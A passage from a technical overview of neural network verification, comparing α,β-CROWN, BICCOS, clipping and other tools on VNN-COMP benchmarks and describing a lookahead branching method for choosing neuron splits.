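| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

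Cuts helped more than clipping on the small oval22 networks but less on the large networks. This is probably because each cut covers only a few of a large network's neurons, while a smaller input box can tighten the bounds on all of them. The two methods work well together. On cifar100, BICCOS cuts alone added two proofs, clipping alone added seven, and the combination added 12.

BICCOS proved 125 and 140 properties on the two large benchmarks in its original paper, and 121 and 138 in this rerun. The difference of four on the first benchmark is larger than some of the differences between methods, so small gains are meaningful only within one set of experiments.

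The gap between α,β-CROWN and other tools is much larger. In the 2024 competition, the verifier PyRAT proved fewer than 70 properties on cifar100 and fewer than 50 on tinyimagenet, and Marabou proved none on either.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. CNN-B-Adv has only about 2.1 million parameters, but BICCOS failed to prove roughly a sixth of its potentially provable images. On tinyimagenet, BICCOS with clipping failed to prove about a twelfth. The number of unstable neurons in the input region probably matters more, and it depends on how the network was trained and how large an input change the property allows.

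Even so, these networks are small by current standards. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and none of these results is evidence that branch and bound could verify one.

### The annual competition

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many tools on the same benchmarks. In 2021, α,β-CROWN won with the highest total score among 12 tools, using β-CROWN for its bounds. The papers on later methods report that α,β-CROWN also won overall in 2022 with GCP-CROWN, in 2024 with BICCOS, and in 2025 with Clip-and-Verify. In 2022, it proved 25 of the 30 properties sampled from oval21, while MN-BaB, the runner-up on that benchmark, proved 19.

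These wins are good evidence that α,β-CROWN is the strongest general-purpose tool, but weak evidence about any one of its methods. The total score covers many kinds of problem, and some of them don't involve split multipliers at all. Zhang and colleagues considered only two of the eight scored benchmarks in 2021 suitable for testing GCP-CROWN. Of the rest, they describe:

- two as having so few inputs that verifiers should split the input box instead of the ReLUs;
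- three as small fully connected networks that a MIP solver can handle directly;
- one as consisting mostly of false properties, which test a tool's ability to find counterexamples.

One of α,β-CROWN's largest leads is on nn4sys, the benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, where it proved 194 properties. PyRAT, the next best tool that Zhou and colleagues list, proved 53. This benchmark calls for input splitting, so β has no ReLU splits to enforce, and the lead must come from other strengths, such as fast bound propagation and support for more types of network. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where most of the leading tools can process every property, α,β-CROWN proved 138 before clipping was added, and five other tools proved between 134 and 139.

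A tool's score also depends on how well it searches for counterexamples, which network formats it can read, and how its developers configured it for each benchmark. Isolating the effect of the multipliers therefore requires running the same program with and without them, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Lookahead branching

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026) returns to the choice of which neuron to split. FSB looks one level ahead by trying a split and bounding the two children. A split that looks good at that stage may still lead to difficult subproblems later, so Davis, Zhou and colleagues look two levels ahead.

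Davis and colleagues' method first selects a few promising neurons with a quick-to-compute score. For each candidate, it bounds the two children, splits each child on another neuron, and bounds the four grandchildren. It then combines the results into a score for the candidate and restores the original state before trying the next. With ten candidates, this takes 60 bound computations per decision, while looking one level ahead takes 20. They use the deeper search only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and switch to a faster rule further down.

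The score has to reward progress in both branches, because the verifier must close both. In Marabou, Davis and colleagues count how many unstable neurons become stable in each branch. If the counts are a and b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3, although both stabilize ten in total. α,β-CROWN uses a similar formula based on how much the bounds improve instead of on neuron counts.

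Lookahead can also produce facts that remain useful whichever neuron the verifier chooses to split. Suppose splitting neuron A makes neuron B active in both branches. Every input belongs to one of the branches, so B is active throughout the original region, and the verifier never needs to split it. Davis and colleagues use such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because in CROWN's backward pass tighter bounds on one neuron can loosen the bounds on another.

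Lookahead consistently reduced running times in tests on Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and solved up to 57% more instances than the existing splitting rules. The two verifiers compute their bounds very differently, so the benefit does not seem to depend on a particular bounding method. α,β-CROWN still uses the multipliers in the same way after each split, but choosing a better neuron to split leaves fewer subproblems to bound.
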